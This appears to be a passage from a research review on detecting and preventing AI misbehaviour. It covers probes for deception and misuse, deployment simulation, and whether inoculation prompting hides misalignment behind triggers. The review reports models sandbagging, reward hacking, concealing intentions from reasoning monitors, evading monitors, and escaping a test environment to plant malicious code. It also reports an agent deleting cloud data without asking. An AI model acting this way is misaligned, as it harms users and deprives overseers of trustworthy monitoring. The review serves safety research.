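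Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) seem to have avoided this problem in *Trust The Typical*. They built a detector from about 40,000 safe English prompts and no harmful ones. It uses three embedding models to measure how closely a new prompt is surrounded by safe ones. On a benchmark of offensive posts, at a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful examples, the detector flagged only 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the guard model DuoGuard. On one multilingual benchmark, its AUROC was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages.

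However, the safe examples in these tests came from the same collection as the detector's training data. The multilingual results therefore show that the detector can tell harmful text in Japanese or Arabic from safe English prompts, but a detector that flagged all non-English text would do just as well. These results do not cover harmless text in a new language, which the Swahili experiment tested. When set to catch 95% of harmful requests, Ganguly and colleagues' detector also flagged at least 22.2% of harmless requests that look suspicious.

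Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high for human review. If 100 out of every million conversations are harmful, a monitor with 46% recall would catch 46 of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. A developer would probably need a second automatic check before sending anything to a person.

### Probes and long prompts

Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They are much cheaper to run than a separate guard model because the monitored model has already calculated the activations. A simple linear probe multiplies each token's activations *h*ⱼ by learned weights *w* and averages the results:

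score = (1/*n*) · Σⱼ *w*ᵀ*h*ⱼ

Unlike an OOD detector, a probe looks for a particular property, such as harmful intent, so it also has to generalise. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on shorter prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed among very large amounts of code. The linear probe missed 99.1% of these attacks, and an attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, missed 87.9%.

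Averaging explains much of this. Suppose a harmful request takes up 10 tokens that each score 5, and the other 990 tokens each score −1. The average is −0.94, so the prompt looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result, which would be 5 in this example. This probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much to train.

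When a probe uses the highest score, a longer prompt gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. One version caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

This result shows that a better design can sometimes replace training data from the target distribution. But the researchers knew that length would be the problem and designed the probe to handle it. The selected probe was much weaker against other shifts, missing 42.5% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

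The researchers also tried passing uncertain cases to a more expensive language model. They used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the error rate was lower than for either system alone, although the margins of error were wide. This is a practical form of review, but it won't catch errors on unfamiliar prompts when the probe is confidently wrong.

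### Choosing directions for deception

A probe may fail on new data even if the model's activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* by training a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios in which the model was honest or deceptive. The probe's AUROC was 0.706 on reports about insider trading, 0.874 on later questions about that trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly.

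To find out whether a better probe was possible, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions in which the training activations varied most. Probes trained on target data within these 100 directions scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the directions contained enough information for a better probe. They then trained probes on the role-playing data again, but used target labels to choose the directions. With about 8 to 15 directions, AUROC rose to 0.929 on the insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging.

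The difficulty is choosing those directions without target labels. Yoo and Skapars tried several rules:

- **Largest variation:** Keeping the directions in which the training activations varied most worked far less well on the two harder tests.
- **Weights of the original probe:** Keeping the directions that the role-playing probe relied on most gave about the same results as using all the activations. Those directions seemed to represent surface features of the role-playing data.
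- **Weights of a target probe:** Even keeping the directions that mattered most to a probe trained on target data did not work reliably. On sandbagging, the result was worse than guessing.
- **Descriptions in words:** A language model read the training examples at the two extremes of each direction, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to generalise. The researchers kept the 19 directions that got the highest rating in two separate runs.

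The last rule used no target data and raised AUROC to 0.881 on the insider trading reports, closing 78% of the gap to the directions chosen with target labels. On sandbagging it reached only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. These results come from one model and one training dataset, but they suggest that a language model's general knowledge can partly replace target data here, as it did when concept ablation used descriptions to find unwanted directions.

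### Probes with few examples or many

Developers may have very few real examples of the behaviour they want to detect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on 1 to 10 examples of spam or dishonesty. Pairing these with many ordinary examples, rather than an equally small number, raised AUROC by about 0.05. This advantage mostly disappeared under distribution shift. When they tested the email spam probes on text messages, the extra ordinary examples raised AUROC by only 0.012 and slightly reduced recall at a 1% false positive rate.

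Artificial examples are easier to collect but may differ from the real behaviour. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared lies that models told because of a prompt with lies they had learned through fine-tuning. For example, one model acted on a belief that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Detectors that did not read the model's written reasoning, including two probes, had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

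A much larger and more varied training set may help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 conversations from 28 sources. About half the conversations contained a lie. The lies usually contradicted something earlier in the conversation, so labelling them didn't require knowing what the model believed. The probes also worked on agents that secretly pursued a second task, and adding data kept improving the results. AUROC was above 0.90 for five of eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues.

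This is the strongest evidence so far that varied training data can make probes generalise to unseen kinds of deception. But on the models with hidden goals, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well. In the agent tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the model a follow-up question after each action and read the probe's score from the answer. In one environment they needed a more specific question to avoid false alarms, and they set the alarm thresholds using the test data. A developer would have to choose the question and the thresholds in advance.

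A detector's hit rate can depend heavily on its threshold even when its AUROC is high. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by agents under pressure and reported an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

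## What developers can know about deployment in advance

The five approaches all assume that the developer has no data from the target distribution. This is too pessimistic for many products. A company about to release a new version of a chat assistant has many conversations with the old version, and most people will probably use the new one in similar ways. The assumption is much closer to the truth for a product that does not exist yet or a failure nobody has imagined.

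Most developers are somewhere in between, and hold some of the following:

| Information | Who can get it | What limits it | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training data | Every developer | It covers only the conditions in which someone collected it | All the training methods, and OOD detectors |
| Environment labels | Developers who recorded where each example came from | There are often few environments, and a spurious cue may hold in all of them | Group DRO, invariant risk minimisation |
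| Generic text | Anyone | It may contain little that resembles the target | Penalties for changing a model's answers |
| A name for the unwanted trait | Anyone who has thought of the failure | A vague description may not work | Inoculation prompting |
| Examples of the trait | Anyone who can write or generate them | Artificial examples may differ from real failures | Preventative steering, inoculation adapters, guard models, probes |
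| A written account of the intended behaviour | Any developer who has decided what they want | A few conflicting training examples can override it | Model spec midtraining, rewards for beneficial traits |
| Past traffic | The company that runs the product | Privacy, changes in use, and the rarity of some failures | Deployment simulation, setting a detector's threshold |
| Public chat logs | Anyone | They are older and rarely involve tools | Deployment simulation by outsiders, generic inputs |
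| Simulated environments | Anyone who can build them, though a company can copy its own systems more closely | A model may notice that they are not real | Tests of agents, training data for probes |

A developer can have the first six before anyone uses the product. Past traffic, by contrast, comes from real use of an earlier model, so it is close to the unlabelled inputs from the target distribution used in domain adaptation.

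### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI published a method for using past traffic, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. The idea is to give a new model real conversations that people had with the old one and see how it replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
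2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Measure how often each known kind occurs, using another model as a grader. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

For example, if the model gives a harassing reply in 20 of 100,000 replayed conversations, the developer expects about 20 in every 100,000 after release. No one has to guess which prompts will lead to bad replies.

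The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and false claims to have finished a task. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

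OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures forecast error as a ratio. For a forecast *f* and a real rate *r*, the error is the larger of *f*/*r* and *r*/*f*, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. The paper reports a median error of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

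Models are also less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests than they are to recognise conventional evaluations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations. For six groups of conventional evaluations, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100%.

### How much the forecasts add

OpenAI's usual evaluations consist of hard prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and deployment simulation predicted whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

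Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The hard prompts drew no extremist replies from any of the models, so the prediction was no change, which counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven times. Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. Simulation still did better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

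A simpler forecast, that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. Many of the rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was more accurate for eight. Developers most want to know about these larger changes, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them, and nobody can identify them before release.

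The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted a rate of 1.7 in 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The method's most encouraging success involved the same behaviour, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. Replaying an old model's conversations can therefore reveal failures in a new model that the original conversations don't contain.

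To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any error that remained had to come from the simulation, for instance because a tool behaved differently than in the real product. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Using conversations with GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.4 changed the estimates by at most a factor of about 2.5. For this pair of models, the shift in what users wrote therefore mattered less than the accuracy of the simulation, which engineers can improve.

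### Failures too rare to appear

A sample of conversations can only reveal failures that occur in it. If a failure happens in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a large random sample of *n* conversations is about 95% when *p* is 3/*n* and 63% when *p* is 1/*n*. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If a product handled a billion conversations a day, that failure would happen about 100 times a day.

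Noticing a new kind of failure takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would find any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, the search could reliably rule out only new failures that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

### Agents that use tools

Replaying is harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

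Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and supplied the simulator with four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, including what the tools returned then
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
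- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This level of realism may not last with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, in which the judge picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of this difference may come from the change of model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed such awareness in 2.8% of the same simulated tasks.

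The simulation was still useful for comparing the two models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model seemed aware it was being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. But OpenAI warns that these results do not directly measure safety outside the company, because employees and customers use the agent differently.

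### What privacy rules out

Even the company that runs a product can't use all of its traffic. Williams and colleagues analysed only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, after automatically removing identifying information. Their main study left out temporary chats, business accounts, employees' conversations, Codex and requests that came through the developer interface. It also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. The forecasts therefore best represent ordinary ChatGPT users who have not opted out. If companies use the model differently, the results may apply poorly to them.

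Outsiders usually have no access to deployment data, because AI companies cannot normally share private conversations with researchers, governments or one another. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

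The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the results with real rates of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues report a version of this test covering GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in which the average error was 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent private traffic. The WildChat results also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old, but it would be a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

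Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader recognise deception. When the reasoning was hidden, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

WildChat is much less useful for agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most related to agents than for the rest. The exact ratio is hard to interpret because they also report an average error of only 3.6 for a group of eight kinds that includes these six, so the two figures must come from different ways of averaging. It is plausible that errors are larger for these six kinds, since the old chats contain few situations in which a model could misuse a tool.

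*WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) extended the WildChat dataset with newer responses from more than 50 open-weight models. This gives developers far more generic text to train on, but it does not add the requests that people now make of agents.

### What deployment data are worth to a probe

Deployment simulation uses past traffic to predict failures. Developers can also train on that traffic, and one study allows a rough estimate of how much this helps. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise when someone uses Beam, a language model from Reflection AI, for cyberattacks.

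Much of their training data came from an automated campaign in which one model tried to get another to carry out harmful tasks. Some of these conversations used real tools in an isolated container. In others, a language model simulated the tools' responses, which is cheaper but can produce inconsistent results in long sessions.

They scored the probes with a version of AUROC that considers only thresholds at which a probe flags at most 10% of harmless passages. A score *s* corresponds to an average recall of

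0.05 + 0.95 · (2*s* − 1)

over false positive rates from 0% to 10%.

On conversations with real tools, a probe trained only on simulated tools did almost as well as one trained on real tools. It scored 0.012 lower (95% interval from 0.025 lower to 0.001 higher), a difference of about two percentage points of average recall.

The source of the conversations mattered much more. Alfano and colleagues trained one probe on the campaign alone and another on a mixture of the campaign, conversations from deployment, and data bought from two vendors. Each training set had about 320,000 labelled passages. The table shows the scores on new conversations.

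| Training data | Tested on the campaign | Tested on deployment and vendor data |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Campaign, deployment and vendor data | 0.930 | 0.836 |

Adding the other sources raised the score on those sources by 0.138, which corresponds to average recall rising from about 43% to 69%. It lowered the score on the campaign by only 0.007. Two other probe designs gained 0.127 and 0.088. Testing only on the campaign would have shown no benefit from the extra data and no sign that the first probe was weak elsewhere.

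The study did not test the added deployment data and vendor data separately, so the gain can't be attributed to deployment data alone. But about four fifths of the test conversations came from deployment, so vendor data would have to transfer very well to explain most of the gain.

Replacing real tools with simulated ones kept the same campaign and its methods of choosing goals and attacks, whereas adding deployment and vendor data brought in other people's requests and ways of working. The results suggest that developers can imitate a tool's output well enough but have more trouble imitating the people who will use the model.

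### When past traffic is a fair substitute

Past traffic is a reasonable stand-in for the target distribution when a company releases a new version of an existing product to the same users. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol before releasing it. OpenAI predicted about the same amount of forbidden content overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When it replayed the conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

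Developers should probably use the most recent conversations. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's lifetime than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

Such a developer can also use past traffic to improve the methods in earlier sections. The conversations could serve as inputs for a penalty on changed answers and as examples of harmless inputs that an OOD detector must learn to accept. Even a small sample could help, as the 20 Swahili conversations did.

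Past traffic is a much worse guide when the product or its users change. If an assistant gains access to people's email, no earlier conversation shows what it will do with an inbox. If a company starts selling a chat assistant to hospitals, nurses' questions may not resemble those of its existing users. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method can cope with a sudden change in models' capabilities.

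Rare situations need specially designed tests. The GPT-6 Astra System Card describes one in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When Astra was not told whether the internet was off limits, it went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. An explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500. Ordinary coding tasks would rarely put a model in this position, so replaying them would probably not reveal the behaviour. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

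Deliberately concealed failures are even harder to forecast, because more traffic does not help if the grader cannot recognise them. Several of OpenAI's categories depend on the model's written reasoning. For instance, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model did not believe it. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to. If a model stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning, the forecast rate of such failures would fall even if its behaviour stayed the same. The check after release would not expose the mistake, because it uses the same grader.

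## Whether unwanted behaviour is removed or only hidden

A model can pass a test for unwanted behaviour because training kept it from learning the behaviour, or because it learned the behaviour only for contexts that the test leaves out. The second explanation is hard to rule out with inoculation prompting, because every training prompt contains an instruction that the test prompts lack. A developer without target data needs to know which explanation is right, since users may supply the missing context.

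### Conditionalisation

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call a trait conditionalised to a pattern if the fine-tuned model shows the trait much more strongly when the pattern is present than across varied prompts without it. The pattern can be any constant feature of the training prompts, such as a fixed system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation).

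Suppose the training replies are in French and in capital letters, and the developer wants the model to learn only the French. If including an instruction to use capitals during training suppresses only the capitals, the model will write French in ordinary letters once the instruction is removed. If everything the model learned depends on the instruction, it will lose both traits. A test that measured only capitals would give the same good result in both cases.

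Any fixed sentence can cause conditionalisation, but selective suppression depends on what the instruction means. Riché and Warncke think inoculation prompting involves some of both. They think the model quickly links the unwanted trait to the instruction that asks for it, but can also link the wanted trait to the same instruction.

### Controls with irrelevant and rephrased prompts

Riché and Warncke repeated and extended seven experiments from the original inoculation papers, using two kinds of control to separate the two effects. One replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about Venus. These sentences did not bring out the traits before training, so their meaning could not explain any suppression. The other used rewordings of the inoculation prompt, usually thousands of them, which kept the meaning but gave the model no fixed wording to rely on.

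The table shows how strong they judged the evidence for each effect to be.

| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | A fixed inoculation prompt suppresses the wanted trait too | Rewording restores some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capital letters | None | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
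| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking in chat | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking in code | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

In a few experiments, an irrelevant sentence suppressed traits as well as an inoculation prompt did, but it was unpredictable which traits it would suppress. In the Spanish setup, however, irrelevant sentences made both traits carry over better. Even using different neutral system prompts in training and testing noticeably reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code.

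Rewording usually brought back the unwanted trait along with the wanted one. With insecure code, rewording undid the reduction in emergent misalignment. Results were best for the pairs of styles, where the wanted trait mostly recovered and the unwanted one rose only slightly or not at all.

The loss of the wanted trait for medical advice and insecure code is less surprising than it looks in the table, because the "wanted" trait in those cases was the narrow bad behaviour itself, which is also the source of the general misalignment. When Riché and Warncke added citing sources to the medical data as a separate wanted trait, inoculation prompting increased that trait.

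These controls show that part of the benefit can be an artefact of the test, but they don't show how large that part is. Rewording removes the fixed sentence, but it may also make it harder for the model to link the unwanted trait to the instruction, so a rise in that trait has two possible causes. Irrelevant sentences don't give a reliable estimate either, because their effects vary with the sentence and the trait. An instruction that describes the training task exactly complicates the estimate further because it can leave the model with almost nothing to learn. Riché and Warncke conclude that the share of the benefit that is an artefact depends strongly on the setup, but they still think that inoculation prompting mainly acts on the unwanted trait when it works well.

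Each data point comes from a single training run on a relatively weak model, and two of the seven replications ran into problems. In the persuasion setup, the replication's model scored about 0.32 before fine-tuning, compared with about 0.08 in the original paper, so fine-tuning lowered the score instead of raising it as it had in the original.

### Conditional misalignment

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked directly for hidden behaviour. The title refers to misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training context. They tested three common remedies: mixing good examples into the harmful data, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting or similar changes to the training prompts. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 100 times, both with and without a cue. For models trained on insecure code,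 the cue was usually a system prompt asking for answers in a code-like format.

The table shows the share of misaligned answers for the first two remedies and for training prompts that presented insecure code as teaching material.

| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
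| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in good data hid the misaligned behaviour but removed little of it. Lowering the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the code-like prompt, although even a little good data seemed to solve the problem on ordinary questions. The prompt's format alone was not responsible, because the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it.

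The subject of a question can also be a cue for misaligned behaviour. Another experiment trained GPT-4o on a dataset in which 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. On three of the questions, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions, but 1.4% to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the sea, fishing or seafood.

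Fine-tuning on good data afterwards worked much better. Unwanted behaviour appeared in 0.41% of answers, or about ten of the 2,400 from three training runs, compared with a quarter of answers after training on 90% insecure code. That was still ten times the rate on ordinary questions, so testing with ordinary questions missed most of the remaining behaviour.

The last row qualifies the earlier finding that insecure code requested for teaching does not cause emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 became misaligned, but only when the test questions also mentioned teaching. With the same cue, only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned.

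A more realistic case comes from Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chat prompts removed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of the model as an agent.

### When the inoculation prompt becomes a trigger

Inoculation prompting left the least predictable triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the assistant malicious. The copies then misbehaved under several harmless system prompts, including some that only asked for honesty. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on copies trained on secure code.

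In another experiment, 90 of about 3,000 training examples contained answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt asked for unexpected characters in role-play. Models trained without this prompt called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as those examples. Most inoculated models did so no more than 1% of the time without a system prompt, but almost always with the inoculation prompt. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also triggered the behaviour, as did some that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt. The results varied greatly between training runs. One loosely similar prompt had no effect on some copies of the model but triggered the behaviour 90% of the time in others. When a different inoculation prompt was used in training, only very similar wording triggered the behaviour.

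Reinforcement learning may leave weaker triggers, because the model learns from its own replies. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions. When the inoculation prompt was restored, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. The same approach did not substantially help Qwen3-32B.

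Written reasoning in the training replies also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misaligned answers under the restored prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of this reduction did not depend on the reasoning, since the rate still fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues attribute these triggers to training data in which every example carries the inoculation prompt, so the model gets no examples of when the unwanted trait should be absent. Their remedy is to give clean examples other prompts, which helps partly because some of those prompts negate the inoculation prompt. Across five setups with three training runs each, when prompts did not ask for the unwanted trait, the remedy reduced it to about the level of models trained only on clean data. It worked about equally well for kinds of prompt that the clean examples had not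 included. The exact inoculation prompt still triggered the trait, as intended.

Moving inoculation to midtraining does not avoid the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token to mark the context in which the unwanted behaviour belongs. Every cue containing the token raised misalignment. Negating the cue or replacing the token with English synonyms often still produced the behaviour, though its strength varied widely between runs.

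### Adapters that leave no prompt behind

Riché and colleagues expect inoculation adapters to remove a trait instead of hiding it, mainly because the developer discards the adapter after training. Even if the model ties the trait to the frozen adapter that supplies it during training, no user can restore that adapter later, whereas a training prompt can reappear in use.

They looked for triggers in three setups where inoculation prompting had left some. Each model answered 48 questions 40 times under six kinds of system prompt, none of which asked for the unwanted trait:

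- **None:** no system prompt at all.
- **Irrelevant:** an unrelated role.
- **Structure:** the sentence pattern of the inoculation prompt, with harmless content.
- **Negated:** the opposite of the inoculation prompt.
- **Keyword:** a harmless sentence with some of the same words.
- **In-domain:** a role related to the subject of the training data.

The first two kinds were baselines. Inoculation prompting let the trait return under the other four, while the plain adapter created no new triggers in any setup. The gated version left weak triggers in one setup, and the complementary version left clear ones in two, though they were much weaker than those from inoculation prompting. These triggers may appear because the task adapter has to produce the trait itself wherever the gates weaken the frozen adapter, and may learn to do so only in certain contexts.

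The comparison favours the adapters because it uses setups in which inoculation prompting had already failed. Inoculation prompting left several triggers in one of two further setups and no clear new ones in the other.

Handwritten prompts cover only the triggers someone has thought of, so Riché and colleagues also ran an automated audit in two of the setups. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model talks to another and tries to draw out harmful behaviour. It held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of four models: one without protection, one trained with an inoculation prompt, one with a plain adapter and one with a gated adapter. The researchers kept the 50 messages that drew the most harmful replies from each model, then tested every model on the combined set. These messages did not make the adapter-trained models significantly more misaligned than the original model.

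Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence that the triggers are absent or much rarer. An audit of 200 turns per model cannot rule out triggers in prompts it never tried. The audit varied the user's messages, while the triggers the researchers had found by hand were in system prompts. The auditor knew the unwanted trait and the subject of the training data, but had to guess what might connect them.

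In another control, an adapter for an unrelated trait reduced the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one, which may mean that the model had linked both traits to the adapter's presence. Users cannot reattach the adapter, but it is unclear whether an ordinary prompt could put the model in a similar internal state.

There is some evidence that a model's internal states predict when a suppressed trait will return. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* tested which prompts brought back a trait that inoculation had suppressed in two Qwen models. The trait returned more strongly when a prompt produced activations similar to those from the inoculated training examples, with average rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.92. Text similarity was a weaker predictor, with correlations of −0.24 to 0.67. The researchers chose the network layer with the highest correlation,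 which biases the activation figures upward, and they did not test whether the activations cause the behaviour. Nobody seems to have run the same test on adapters.

### What a test would have to show

A convincing test of removal has to restore the training context and still find no more misbehaviour than in a model that never learned it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) includes the first half of this, testing inoculated models both without a system prompt and with the training prompt restored. The comparison with another model matters because a prompt that asks for malice can make an ordinary model misbehave too. Riché and colleagues therefore define the strength of a trigger *P* as

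[*U*(*P*, trained) − *U*(*N*, trained)] − [*U*(*P*, original) − *U*(*N*, original)]

where *U* is the rate of the unwanted trait and *N* is a neutral prompt. Suppose a prompt raises the rate from 1% to 40% in the trained model and from 0% to 35% in the original. The strength is 39 − 35 = 4 percentage points, so most of the increase has nothing to do with the harmful training. If the original model had stayed at 0%, the strength would be 39 points.

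A model fine-tuned on clean data is a useful second comparison. Riché and colleagues found that openly asking for the unwanted trait could bring it out even after clean training, though less strongly. They suspect that any fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals.

Further training can also expose behaviour that a remedy has only suppressed. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, taught GPT-OSS-20B to follow hints pointing to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. They then suppressed this behaviour and trained the model on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The table shows how often a hint turned a right answer into the wrong one.

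| Suppression method | After suppression | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning that also starts from partly written bad answers | 2.0% | 4.1% |

The increases suggest that some of the habit survived. But the original model already followed such hints 26.1% of the time before it was taught to, so the unrelated training may have partly restored its ordinary behaviour. The same test barely changed emergent misalignment from insecure code.

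He and colleagues also retrained the models on the harmful data. With 18,000 examples of insecure code, misalignment returned to 14.82% in models where fine-tuning had suppressed it, but stayed under 2% in those treated with the last method in the table. This test helps in judging how long a safeguard will last, but it is weaker evidence about whether the behaviour was only hidden, because any model can learn from harmful data. To show that the behaviour was still there, researchers would have to find that the treated model relearns it faster than a comparable model that had never displayed it.

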